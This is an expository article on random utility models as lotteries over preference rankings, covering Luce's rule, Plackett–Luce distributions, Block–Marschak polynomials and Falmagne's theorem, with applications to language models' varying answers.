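# Random utility models as lotteries over preference rankings, and whether varying answers amount to many agents

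## Varying answers, menus and rankings

A random utility model is a mathematical description of a chooser whose answers to the same question vary. It assumes that the values the chooser places on the options are drawn at random each time the question comes up, and that the chooser picks the option with the highest value. Psychologists and economists built such models to describe people. Researchers now apply them to language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose answers also vary.

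Suppose someone asks a language model 100 times, each time in a new conversation, whether Lisbon, Oslo or Prague should host a conference. The model answers Lisbon 50 times, Oslo 30 times and Prague 20 times. These figures are only illustrative, but real experiments also repeat the same question many times. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) had two models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, choose from sets of Apple Watches, and asked each model each question 2,000 times.

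A *menu* is the set of options offered in one question. The *choice probability* ρ(x, D) is the long-run share of times the chooser picks option x from menu D. A hundred answers only estimate it. If Lisbon's true probability is 0.5, the share observed in 100 answers will typically be off by about five percentage points, and the share in 2,000 answers by about one. A *strict ranking* orders all the options from best to worst with no ties. Three cities have six strict rankings, and the 18 watches in the experiment have about 6.4 quadrillion.

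A *lottery over rankings* is one fixed probability distribution over strict rankings. Each choice works like this: chance draws a ranking from the lottery, and the chooser picks the available option that stands highest in it. So ρ(x, D) is the total probability of all the rankings that place x above everything else in D. The lottery stays the same whatever the menu. Here is one that reproduces the answers about the conference, with the pick that each ranking produces from each menu:

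| Ranking, best first | Probability | All three cities | Lisbon or Oslo | Oslo or Prague | Lisbon or Prague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon, Oslo, Prague | 0.5 | Lisbon | Lisbon | Oslo | Lisbon |
| Oslo, Prague, Lisbon | 0.3 | Oslo | Oslo | Oslo | Prague |
| Prague, Lisbon, Oslo | 0.2 | Prague | Lisbon | Prague | Prague |

With all three cities on offer, the lottery gives shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, as in the data. It also predicts choices from menus that nobody has tried yet. If Prague is removed, its 20 percent goes to Lisbon, which then beats Oslo by 70 to 30. If Oslo is removed instead, Lisbon and Prague tie.

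Those predictions make the lottery testable. Choices from a single menu can't contradict it, because some lottery matches any three shares that add up to one. If Lisbon's share is half, for example, rankings with Lisbon on top get half the probability, and the other two options get their shares the same way. When the same lottery has to fit several menus, the data can contradict it, and there is an exact test for whether they do.

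### How a language model comes to vary its answers

A language model writes its reply one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each token the network computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the token. As Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write it, a token i with score u_i has probability

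exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is the *temperature*, a setting that whoever runs the model can often change. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the token with the highest score, and a high one evens them out. If the three cities have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent at temperature 1, the same scores give Lisbon 66 percent at temperature 0.5 and 42 percent at temperature 2. Temperature 1 leaves the network's own probabilities as they are. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) contains a check of this with 1,000 runs of a purchase question about Pampers. At temperature 1 the average of the sampled choices nearly matched the average of the probabilities behind them, while lower temperatures over-represented the leading brand.

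A language model's choice probabilities therefore depend on its settings and on how it is asked. Buchanan and Foster found that changing an option's position in the menu can change the value a model attaches to it. Chang and colleagues therefore shuffled the watches at every query, which averages the effect of position into the choice probability without removing it from the model. Temperature can also change a model's choices under each prompt without much changing their average across prompts. *Matching pennies* is a two-player game in which predictable play loses. For a version with unequal prizes, *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports that choices under each prompt became less deterministic as temperature rose. Yet for one model, Gemma 4, the share of one action, pooled over three prize levels, moved only from 28.1 to 31.7 percent.

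Asking each question in a new conversation, or *fresh-context sampling*, keeps one answer from influencing the next. Within a conversation, the network computes its scores from input that includes the earlier text. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a study of brand preferences in 102 models, illustrates the difference. Each model answered one-name questions ("Name a running shoe brand") eight times per product category. In a separate task, models were asked for a recommendation and then, in the same conversation, which brand they would pick. The second answer is not another independent draw, because it follows a reply that already contains recommendations.

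Researchers can run an open-weight model themselves and read its scores directly. For closed models, they have to count answers. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) describes a typical setup, with ten separate samples per prompt and a reply format that permits only (A) or (B). In some of its runs on an open model, the model reasons at length before answering. Chance then enters at every step of the reasoning, so the scores for the answer differ from run to run.

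### From fluctuating judgments to random orderings

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the observation that a person who compares the same two items twice, such as two weights or two specimens of handwriting, does not always give the same verdict. He supposed that each item produces an inner response that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer reports whichever item produces the stronger response at the time. How often each item wins then measures the distance between their typical values. In the simplest version, Case V, the responses fluctuate equally and independently along a normal curve. If one item wins 76 percent of the comparisons, its typical value is one standard deviation above the other's.

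Economists had less use for fluctuation, because their theory of utility assumed a chooser with stable preferences. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak list five ways to respond to inconsistent choices. One can call every inconsistency a mistake and keep the theory as a norm. One can say that the experimenter described the options wrongly, since a dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes are different things. One can read each reversal as indifference, though they feared that people would then turn out to be indifferent between almost everything. One can define preference by the frequency of choice while leaving probability out of the axioms. Davidson and Marschak chose a fifth way, writing the choice probabilities into the axioms.

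H. D. Block and Marschak took this furthest in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, a 1959 discussion paper published in 1960. They wanted to replace absolute consistency, where a person always makes the same choice, with stochastic consistency, where choices may vary but their probabilities must be consistent with one another. The random orderings in the title are the lotteries over rankings in the table above.

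### One fluctuating person or many steady ones

The probabilities in the table of cities could come from many people or from one. Suppose that, of a hundred delegates with permanent rankings, fifty hold the first ranking, thirty the second and twenty the third. An organiser who stops delegates at random and asks each for a choice will record the probabilities in the table. A single delegate whose ranking changes with mood would produce the same record by waking up with the first ranking on half of all mornings, the second on three in ten and the third on the rest.

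Both readings date back to Thurstone. His Case I concerns one observer who judges the same pairs many times, and his Case II concerns a group whose members judge each pair once. He extended his law from Case I to Case II, but warned that a normal curve could be safely assumed for a group only if it had not split into camps with prejudices for or against particular features. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, also distinguish differences among people from changes within one agent, who may vary through error or a liking for randomising. Chang and colleagues introduce the model as describing choices by a population of agents with different strict rankings, although one of their two applications is to single language models.

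Single answers given on separate occasions cannot show which of the two readings is right. Several answers from the same delegate on different days would, because only a steady delegate repeats the same ranking. For a language model, it is less clear what counts as "the same delegate". When each answer is sampled in a fresh context, every conversation runs the same network, but nothing passes from one conversation to the next.

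### Two meanings of "random utility"

A *utility function* gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options. In the wide sense, a random utility model is any model in which the chooser maximises a utility function drawn at random. The numbers for different options may depend on each other in any way. Block and Marschak showed that, ties aside, every such model gives the same choice probabilities as some lottery over rankings. Chang and colleagues use the term in this sense and define the model as a probability distribution over strict rankings.

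Much of the recent work on language models uses "random utility model" in a narrower sense. In a *fixed-score noise model*, each option has one fixed score plus independent noise drawn from the same distribution. Thurstone's Case V is one example. Another is the Bradley–Terry model, in which option i, with score θ_i, beats option j with probability exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_i) + exp(θ_j)). *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses "random utility models" only for this family. It tests language models against *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then i beats k at least as often as the larger of those two shares. Fixed-score models satisfy this because the score gap between i and k is at least as wide as the gap between i and j or between j and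 k, and a wider gap never lowers the winning share.

Lotteries over rankings need not obey strong stochastic transitivity. In the table, Lisbon beats Oslo 70 percent of the time and Oslo beats Prague 80 percent of the time, so strong stochastic transitivity would require Lisbon to beat Prague at least 80 percent of the time, but it does so only half the time. If the three rankings had equal weight, the result would be a cycle in which Lisbon beats Oslo, Oslo beats Prague and Prague beats Lisbon, each by two to one. A finding that some language model violates "random utility" may therefore rule out only a single list of scores with added noise. The alternative that Chawla and colleagues prefer, a mixture of several noisy score lists, is also a random utility model in the wide sense.

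The softmax rule adds to the confusion because it is exactly a fixed-score noise model. Buchanan and Foster state this result for noise from the *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve, and it has a short proof. If we add τε_i to each score u_i, where the ε_i are independent Gumbel draws, the option with the largest total is the one with the smallest value of exp(−u_i/τ) · exp(−ε_i). That product behaves like the waiting time for a random event that occurs at rate exp(u_i/τ). The probability that a given option's event occurs first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

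But the result covers one prompt at a time. Removing Prague from the menu changes the prompt, so the network computes new scores. If the scores of Lisbon and Oslo stayed the same, their shares would keep the ratio of 50 to 30 and Lisbon would get 62.5 percent, not the 70 percent in the table. The softmax rule allows those scores to change. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a plainly inferior third asset to a menu can shift the strength of a model's preference between the other two. We therefore can't tell from softmax sampling alone whether one lottery over rankings fits a language model's answers to different menus.

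The choice between wide and narrow can also reverse the conclusion about a chooser, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid show for gambles. Suppose a person chooses between a sure payment and a larger, riskier one, and then between the same two payments with the chance of winning each cut to a quarter of what it was. Someone who maximises expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, should choose the same way in both pairs. If the sure payment leads by one unit of expected utility in the first pair, the safer option leads by a quarter of a unit in the second. With independent logistic noise on the difference, this person chooses the safer option 73 percent of the time in the first pair and 56 percent in the second, and so appears to have changed preferences. If the person's utility for money is instead drawn at random, each draw favours the same option in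 both pairs, so the person chooses the safer option equally often in both.

### Many agents, or another way to write the probabilities

Chawla and colleagues conclude from their mixtures that a language model is a collection of perspectives, "not […] singular but plural", a view they call the "parliament of thoughts". Millions of authors with incompatible values wrote the text on which language models train, and many annotators supplied the feedback that shapes them afterwards. In a footnote, they say more cautiously that the models behave *as if* preference orderings generated their answers, and they make no claim about the mechanism.

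Every random utility model in the wide sense is equivalent to a lottery over preference rankings, so any choices that fit such a model can be described this way. A fair coin can be described as a lottery that puts heads above tails half the time and tails above heads the other half, yet nobody infers that the coin contains two agents with opposite tastes. A committee that sends a random member to answer each question can produce the same probabilities, and it does consist of several agents. Unless we accept that the coin contains two agents, the lottery is only another way of writing the choice probabilities, and a claim of many agents needs other evidence.

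## Turning random utilities into a lottery over rankings

Random utility models and lotteries over rankings are equivalent for any finite set of options and for every menu at once. Yellott credits this theorem to Block and Marschak in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (1980), and Saito proves it in a few lines in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models* (2019).

### From utilities to rankings and back

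Suppose a delegate's taste for sun on a given day is a number T, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Lisbon is worth T to the delegate, Prague is worth 1 − T, and Oslo is always worth 0.6. The utilities can take infinitely many values, but they put the cities in only four orders:

| Taste for sun, T | Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1 | Lisbon, Oslo, Prague | 0.4 |
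| 0.5 to 0.6 | Oslo, Lisbon, Prague | 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Oslo, Prague, Lisbon | 0.1 |
| 0 to 0.4 | Prague, Oslo, Lisbon | 0.4 |

The delegate picks Lisbon over Oslo when T is above 0.6, which happens 40 percent of the time. The lottery in the table gives the same figure, since only its first ranking places Lisbon above Oslo. The lottery also matches the delegate's choice probabilities for every other menu.

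The general proof sorts the draws in the same way. For each strict ranking π, let ν(π) be the probability that the utilities, from largest to smallest, put the options in the order π. Every draw without ties belongs to exactly one ranking, so these probabilities add up to one and form a lottery. Option x has the largest utility in menu D exactly when the ranking for that draw places x above everything else in D. So

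ρ(x, D) = Σ ν(π), summed over the rankings π that place x above the rest of D.

The definition of ν does not refer to any menu, so the same lottery works for every menu. The proof also does not require the utilities to be independent. In the example they are dependent, because Prague's utility is lower whenever Lisbon's is higher.

Conversely, a lottery over rankings of n options can be turned into random utilities. For each ranking drawn, the best option gets utility n, the next gets n − 1, and so on down to 1. On any menu, the option with the largest utility is the one ranked highest, so the choice probabilities stay the same. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (2020) uses the same two steps for tasks in which people name both the best and the worst option on a menu.

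Converting the utilities into rankings discards the strength of each preference. The delegate greatly prefers Lisbon to Oslo when T is 0.99 and barely prefers it when T is 0.61, but both days count towards the first ranking. Squaring all three utilities, every day or only on some days, would leave the table unchanged. Choice probabilities therefore can't show how strong the preferences are unless we also assume something about how the utilities vary.

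### What happens when utilities tie

The proof leaves out draws in which two options have equal utility. If the chooser always picks exactly one option, and if the choice probability of an option is the probability that no other option has a higher utility, such draws must have probability zero. Saito shows this with a pair of options, x and y:

ρ(x, {x, y}) + ρ(y, {x, y}) = P(x is at least as good as y) + P(y is at least as good as x) = 1 + P(x and y tie).

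The left side equals one, so the probability of a tie is zero. If Lisbon were better half the time, Oslo were better 40 percent of the time, and they tied the other 10 percent, the two choice probabilities would be 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to more than one. In the example with the taste for sun, ties occur at T = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, but T has a continuous distribution, so the probability of drawing any of those exact values is zero.

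If ties have positive probability, the model needs a tie-breaking rule, as *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) points out for choosers who must pick a single option. Some rules, such as a fair draw, still give a lottery over strict rankings, because we can shuffle the options beforehand and rank tied ones in their shuffled order. The subtitle of Corbin and Marley's *Random utility models with equality* (1974) calls models with ties "an apparent, but not actual, generalization". But if the rule can change from menu to menu, we could always give every option the same utility and let the rule produce any choice probabilities we like, so the utilities would explain nothing.

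Language models do not choose evenly between identical options. Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models menus in which options A and B were the same investment portfolio. They scored the answers from 1, for an even split, to 0, for a model that put all its probability on one label. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.836, about as uneven as a 58 to 42 split. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.000. Shuffling the order of the options, as Chang and colleagues did with the watches, would split even Gemma's choices equally between the two options on average.

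### Why one menu proves nothing

A lottery over rankings can match any choice probabilities on a single menu, as it did the shares of the three cities, if each option is ranked first with the probability that it is chosen. This is true whether the chooser is a person, a roulette wheel or a program that picks cities by the last digit of the clock, so such a fit gives no information about the chooser.

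If three options a, b and c have choice probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, one lottery that fits gives the ranking abc (a best, then b, then c) probability 0.6, bca 0.3 and cba 0.1. Many others fit too, because we can divide the 0.6 in any way between abc and acb, the 0.3 between bac and bca, and the 0.1 between cab and cba.

A second menu removes some of that freedom. When c is no longer on offer, its 0.1 is divided between a and b according to which comes higher in the rankings that put c first. So under any lottery that fits the first menu, a is chosen over b between 60 and 70 percent of the time. If a chooser picks a only 55 percent of the time when c is absent, no single lottery fits both menus, although each menu could be fitted separately. With data on all the menus, Block–Marschak polynomials, which are alternating sums of choice probabilities, give the exact test.

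### How one list of scores produces six rankings

The same probabilities, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, also come from a chooser who seems to have nothing to do with multiple rankings. Give a, b and c the fixed weights 6, 3 and 1, and let the probability of each option be its weight divided by the total weight of the menu:

ρ(x, D) = w(x) / Σ w(y), summed over the options y in D.

This is *Luce's rule*, named after the psychologist Duncan Luce. If we write each weight as the exponential of a score, Luce's rule becomes softmax at temperature 1. Here the scores are the natural logarithms of the weights, about 1.79, 1.10 and 0.

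As with softmax, adding independent Gumbel noise to each score and choosing the option with the largest total reproduces the rule. The noise for each option is −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the draws for a, b and c are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the noise is −0.48, 2.25 and 0.37, and the totals are 1.32, 3.35 and 0.37. The chooser therefore picks b from the full menu. The totals also rank the options b, a, c, so the same draw determines the choice from every smaller menu. For example, the chooser picks a when only a and c are available.

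How often each order comes up follows from the waiting-time argument for softmax. Each option corresponds to a random event whose rate is its weight, and the option whose event occurs first wins. Once a winner has emerged, the others are no closer to their own events than they were at the start, because a random event at a constant rate is never overdue. They compete afresh with the same weights. The second place therefore follows Luce's rule among the remaining options, and so does every later place:

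| Ranking, best first | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 6/10 × 3/4 | 0.450 |
| a, c, b | 6/10 × 1/4 | 0.150 |
| b, a, c | 3/10 × 6/7 | 0.257 |
| b, c, a | 3/10 × 1/7 | 0.043 |
| c, a, b | 1/10 × 6/9 | 0.067 |
| c, b, a | 1/10 × 3/9 | 0.033 |

This is the *Plackett–Luce distribution*. *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations* (2019) defines it as choosing the options one at a time, without putting any back. Programmers find it quicker to add noise to the utilities once and sort the options. *PLR* (2026) does this to try different orders for the worked examples in a language model's prompt.

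So a single fixed list of three scores, with noise, gives a lottery over six rankings, all with positive probability. With ten options, it would give a lottery over 3,628,800 rankings, and counting each ranking as an agent would mean counting millions of agents for one list of ten scores. Temperature also changes the lottery. The ranking abc has probability 0.70 at temperature 0.5 and 0.30 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, so do the probabilities of the other five rankings.

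### How special Luce's rule is

Luce's rule can produce only a small part of the choice probabilities that lotteries over rankings can. It has one fewer free parameter than there are options, so with three options it has two, whereas a lottery over their six rankings has five. Its defining property is *Luce's choice axiom*. As Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) state it in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, the probability of choosing *a* from a large menu equals the probability that the choice falls in a smaller menu containing *a*, times the probability of choosing *a* from that smaller menu.

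If all choice probabilities are positive, the axiom implies Luce's rule. Let w(x) be the probability of choosing x from the set of all the options. For any menu D that contains x, the axiom implies that w(x) equals ρ(x, D) times the sum of w over D. Dividing by that sum gives the rule. Removing an option therefore never changes the odds between the others. With c removed, a beats b with probability 6/9, so the odds are still two to one. The lottery that puts 0.6 on abc, 0.3 on bca and 0.1 on cba agrees with Luce's rule on the full menu, but under it a beats b with probability 0.6 instead of 6/9.

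Some choosers satisfy the axiom even though they never pick certain options. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that these choosers first use a fixed preference to narrow the menu to its best options, then pick among those by Luce's rule. With finitely many options, this is also a lottery over rankings. If a and b tie for best, with weights of 2 to 1, and both are better than c, the ranking abc has probability 2/3 and bac has probability 1/3.

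*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) notes that only Gumbel noise produces Luce's axiom in a model of fixed scores plus independent, identically distributed noise. Yellott adds that choices between pairs are not enough to show this, because other kinds of noise can match the Gumbel probabilities for every pair, though not for menus of three.

Luce's rule also gives a different lottery if the chooser starts from the worst option. Suppose the chooser names the worst of the three first, by Luce's rule with the weights inverted to 1/6, 1/3 and 1, and then the worse of the remaining two. The probabilities for each pair stay the same, with a above b two times in three, but the probability of the ranking acb rises from 0.15 to 0.19. Block and Marschak proved that the two procedures agree exactly only when the chooser is indifferent between all the options. For three options,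 according to Yellott, the gap is never more than 0.05, which is too small for an experiment to detect in practice. Still, a lottery fitted to choices of the best option may not predict choices of the worst.

Mixtures of score lists break Luce's rule more visibly. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the weights of a, b and c are 6, 3 and 1 or 1, 3 and 6. Averaging the two Plackett–Luce distributions gives a new lottery over the same six rankings. From the full menu, a gets 35 percent and b gets 30. When only a and b are on offer, b gets 54 percent. No single list of weights can produce that reversal. The mixture and each of its two components give positive probability to all six rankings, so the number of components can't be inferred from the number of rankings. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026), a theory of how one language model could serve users who disagree, uses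 a class of random utility preferences that includes both such mixtures and populations of people with fixed rankings.

### A language model's one-word answer

Suppose a language model must answer a prompt with one word, and the softmax rule gives the words a, b and c probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table for the weights 6, 3 and 1 is then a lottery over rankings that reproduces these probabilities. The same construction works for any model and any fixed prompt.

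A model scores every token in its vocabulary, so some probability can go to tokens that are not on the menu. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions, Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than the permitted labels. If researchers discard those replies, the ratios between the remaining probabilities stay the same, and so does the lottery over the permitted answers. If a model reasons at length before it answers, the argument for a single menu still shows that a lottery can describe its final answers, though that lottery may not come from a natural list of scores.

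A program can add Gumbel noise to each option's score and pick the option with the highest result, in which case the noisy scores rank all the options. It can also pick one without ranking the rest, by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and seeing which option's piece contains a random number. Both methods give the same choice probabilities, so no number of answers to the prompt could show which one the software used.

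Whether one lottery also fits the answers to other menus depends on how the menu changes. Researchers with access to the scores could keep the prompt and block the token for c. The scores of a and b would stay the same, so Luce's rule would hold for every menu made this way, but the model would still receive a prompt that offers c.

Even with fixed scores, a sampling setting can break Luce's rule. *Top-p sampling* keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold, and Buchanan and Foster switched it off for this reason. With weights of 6, 3 and 1 for a, b and c and a threshold of 0.8, the model never outputs c when all three words are available, but outputs it a quarter of the time when only b and c are. A lottery over rankings still fits these choices, with probabilities of 5/12 for abc, 1/4 for acb and 1/3 for bac.

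Experiments usually change the menu by rewriting the prompt, which also changes the scores, and no theorem guarantees that the new probabilities fit the old lottery. When Buchanan and Foster added their inferior third asset to a pair, they also measured how far the scores moved. Their index is 1 if the odds between the original pair stay the same, and 2/(1 + k) if the odds change by a factor of k. All 12 models averaged below 1, from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. In a single comparison, those values would mean that the odds changed by factors of about 1.2 and 15.

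Such shifts rule out one fixed list of scores for both menus. A lottery over rankings allows larger shifts, but only up to a limit. If the inferior asset is the least popular of the three, removing it can add at most its own share to either of the others, so the odds between them can at most double or halve. A doubling corresponds to an index of 0.667. Four of the seven open-weight models, whose probabilities Buchanan and Foster read directly from the scores, averaged less than that. So in at least some comparisons, either these models chose the inferior asset more often than one of the two better assets, or no single lottery fits their choices from the two menus with the options in a given order.

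## Testing a complete set of choice probabilities

Comparing choices from two menus can rule out a lottery over rankings, but it can't show that one exists, because the same lottery must also fit every other menu. If we know the choice probabilities for every menu, we can test exactly whether such a lottery exists. The test adds and subtracts these probabilities in a fixed pattern, and a lottery exists if and only if none of the results is negative. Missing menus and sampling error complicate the test, so we set them aside for now.

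### What a Block–Marschak polynomial measures

Suppose a lottery over rankings produces the choices among four options, a, b, c and d, and we want the probability that a beats b but loses to both c and d. No single menu gives this figure, because a choice shows only which option beat all the others. But we can work it out. The rankings that put a above b have a total probability of ρ(a, {a, b}). Some of them also put a above c, so we subtract ρ(a, {a, b, c}). Some put a above d, so we subtract ρ(a, {a, b, d}) too. We have now subtracted the rankings in which a beats all three others twice, and must add them back once:

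K({a, b}, a) = ρ(a, {a, b}) − ρ(a, {a, b, c}) − ρ(a, {a, b, d}) + ρ(a, {a, b, c, d}).

This way of correcting for overlaps is called inclusion–exclusion, and the result is a *Block–Marschak polynomial*. For any menu D and any option x in D, the general formula is

K(D, x) = Σ (−1)^|E∖D| ρ(x, E), summed over all menus E that contain D.

The exponent |E∖D| is the number of options that E adds to D, so the term for D has a plus sign, terms for menus with one more option have a minus sign, terms for menus with two more have a plus sign, and so on. If D contains all the options, the sum has a single term and K(D, x) = ρ(x, D).

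Under a lottery over rankings, K(D, x) is the probability of drawing a ranking that places x above the rest of D and below everything outside D. The order within each of these two groups does not matter.

Saito presents a general proof from Pattanaik and Barbera's *Falmagne and the Rationalizability of Stochastic Choices in Terms of Random Orderings* (1986). The main step is to count how often each ranking enters the sum. For any ranking, let L be the set of x and everything ranked below it. The ranking picks x from a menu E exactly when E contains x and lies inside L. So the ranking enters the sum once for every menu E that contains D and lies inside L.

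If D does not fit inside L, there is no such menu, and the ranking contributes nothing to K(D, x). If L equals D, the ranking's probability is counted once, with a plus sign. If L is larger than D, each such menu consists of D plus some subset of the extra options. Any non-empty set has as many subsets of even size as of odd size, so the plus and minus terms cancel. K(D, x) is therefore the total probability of the rankings for which L equals D.

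### Falmagne's theorem

Since no probability is negative, a lottery over rankings can't exist if any K(D, x) is below zero. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) credits this half of the theorem to Block and Marschak. Doignon and Saito (2023), in *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, are more sparing, and credit them only with the case where D has two options. The psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne extended the inequalities to menus of every size and then proved the harder half, that nothing can go wrong if they all hold. His result appeared in *A representation theorem for finite random scale systems* (1978):

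*A lottery over rankings reproduces a complete set of choice probabilities if and only if K(D, x) ≥ 0 for every menu D and every option x in D.*

Doignon and Saito note in *Random ordering models and flow polytopes* that Falmagne's proof works up from smaller sets of options to larger ones. Saito writes that Pattanaik and Barbera found the same theorem independently, although the title of their note shows that they had learned of Falmagne's by the time they published. McClellon (2015), in *Non-Additive Random Utility Functions*, credits Pattanaik and Barbera with popularizing the theorem among economists.

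The theorem is useful because its condition involves only choice probabilities, so applying it doesn't require a search through the rankings. Ten options have millions of rankings but only 5,120 Block–Marschak polynomials, and some of those need no checking. When D is the full set, the polynomial is itself a choice probability and can't be negative. When D contains a single option, McClellon shows that the inequality follows from the others. Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023) prove in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives* that each remaining inequality is needed, because some set of choice probabilities violates only that one. This leaves 6 inequalities for three options, 24 for four and 5,100 for ten.

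### Three options that pass the test

Suppose a chooser faced with a, b and c picks a 40 percent of the time, b 30 percent and c 30 percent. When only two options are on offer, the chooser picks a over b half the time, a over c half the time, and b over c 60 percent of the time. The six polynomials that need checking are these:

| Polynomial | Calculation | Value | Event under a lottery | Ranking |
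|---|---|---|---|---|
| K({b, c}, b) | 0.6 − 0.3 | 0.3 | b beats c, loses to a | a, b, c |
| K({b, c}, c) | 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.1 | c beats b, loses to a | a, c, b |
| K({a, c}, a) | 0.5 − 0.4 | 0.1 | a beats c, loses to b | b, a, c |
| K({a, c}, c) | 0.5 − 0.3 | 0.2 | c beats a, loses to b | b, c, a |
| K({a, b}, a) | 0.5 − 0.4 | 0.1 | a beats b, loses to c | c, a, b |
| K({a, b}, b) | 0.5 − 0.3 | 0.2 | b beats a, loses to c | c, b, a |

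All six values are positive, so a lottery exists. With three options we can also read the lottery off the table, because each event fits only one ranking. If b beats c and loses to a, the ranking must be abc, so abc has probability 0.3. The six probabilities add up to one and reproduce the data. For example, a stands above b in the rankings abc, acb and cab, whose probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 add up to the required 0.5.

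The polynomial for a single option gives the probability that the option comes last. For a, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.4, which matches the combined probability of the rankings bca and cba. The polynomial is 0.2 for b and 0.4 for c.

### When a larger menu helps an option

Now suppose a chooser picks a 40 percent of the time from {a, b}, but 50 percent of the time from {a, b, c}. Then

K({a, b}, a) = 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1,

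and no lottery over rankings exists, whatever the other choice probabilities are. The ranking c, a, b would need a probability of minus 10 percent. It is easy to see why no lottery can produce such choices. Every ranking that puts a above both b and c also puts a above b, so a can't win more often against two rivals than against one of them.

The chooser has violated *regularity*, the condition that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) traces the condition to Block and Marschak. Many common models of choice satisfy it, including Luce's rule.

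People sometimes violate it. Berbeglia (2018), in *The Generalized Stochastic Preference Choice Model*, collects several experiments, two of them by the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson and the psychologist Amos Tversky. In one, 60 people chose between an Emerson microwave oven and a Panasonic, and 43 percent took the Panasonic. Another 61 people could also choose a second, more expensive Panasonic. Of these, 13 percent took the more expensive model, and the share of the first Panasonic rose to 60 percent. In the other experiment, buyers split evenly between cameras priced at $169.99 and $239.99. When a third camera at $469.99 was added, the share of the $239.99 model rose to 57 percent.

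If these percentages were exact choice probabilities, the polynomials would be −0.17 for the microwave oven and −0.07 for the camera. But the percentages are estimates. With about 60 people in each group, the 17-point rise is a little less than two standard errors, so the microwave experiment alone is suggestive but not conclusive.

The best-known violation is the *decoy effect*, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Berbeglia recounts an experiment in which students chose between subscriptions to *The Economist*. One group could choose online access alone or a bundle of print and online access. The bundle was considerably more popular in a second group, which could also choose print alone. The political scientist Kaisa Herne found decoy effects when people chose which economic union an imaginary country should join.

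A negative polynomial rules out only populations in which everyone has a fixed ranking and takes the best option available. Berbeglia, for example, reproduces the camera data exactly with four types of buyer. Three types, making up 72 percent of buyers, take their favourite among the cameras on offer. The other 28 percent rank the cameras on offer from most expensive to cheapest and take the second. They buy the $169.99 camera when the only alternative is the $239.99 one, but buy the $239.99 camera when the $469.99 one is also on sale.

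Even such buyers can't produce every violation. Berbeglia proves that in any population of this kind, the share who buy nothing never rises when the menu grows. But a long menu may put some shoppers off buying anything, which is one form of *choice overload*. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* cites experiments in which violations of regularity revealed this effect.

### Why regularity is not enough for four options

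With three options, checking regularity is enough. Each of the six inequalities compares an option's probability of being chosen from a pair with its probability of being chosen from the full menu. With four options, 12 of the 24 inequalities are also regularity conditions, but the other 12 concern pairs and have four terms each. Choice probabilities can satisfy regularity and still violate the four-term inequalities.

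Berbeglia gives an example that goes back to the economists Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter. A shopper can buy one of up to three products or buy nothing, so "nothing" is the fourth option. With one product on the shelf, the shopper buys nothing half the time. With two, the probability of buying nothing is 0.4, and with three it is 0.25. Whenever the shopper does buy, each available product is equally likely. Nothing in this pattern violates regularity, since every addition to the shelf lowers the share of everything already there. But for "nothing" on a menu with product 1, the polynomial is

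0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.25 = −0.05.

The rankings that put "nothing" above product 1 have a total probability of 0.5. Among them, the rankings that also put "nothing" above product 2 have a probability of 0.4, and so do those that also put it above product 3. Two groups of 0.4 within a total of 0.5 must overlap by at least 0.3. The overlap consists of the rankings that put "nothing" above all three products, but the shopper's choices imply a probability of only 0.25 for those rankings.

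McClellon cites an interpretation of this kind of inequality by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Adding c to {a, b} must lower the probability of choosing a by at least as much as adding c to {a, b, d} does. This is because c replaces a only under rankings that put c above a and a above everything else on the menu, and when d is on the menu, a must rank above d too. The shopper violates the inequality, because adding product 2 lowers the probability of buying nothing by 10 points when only product 1 is on the shelf, but by 15 when product 3 is there too.

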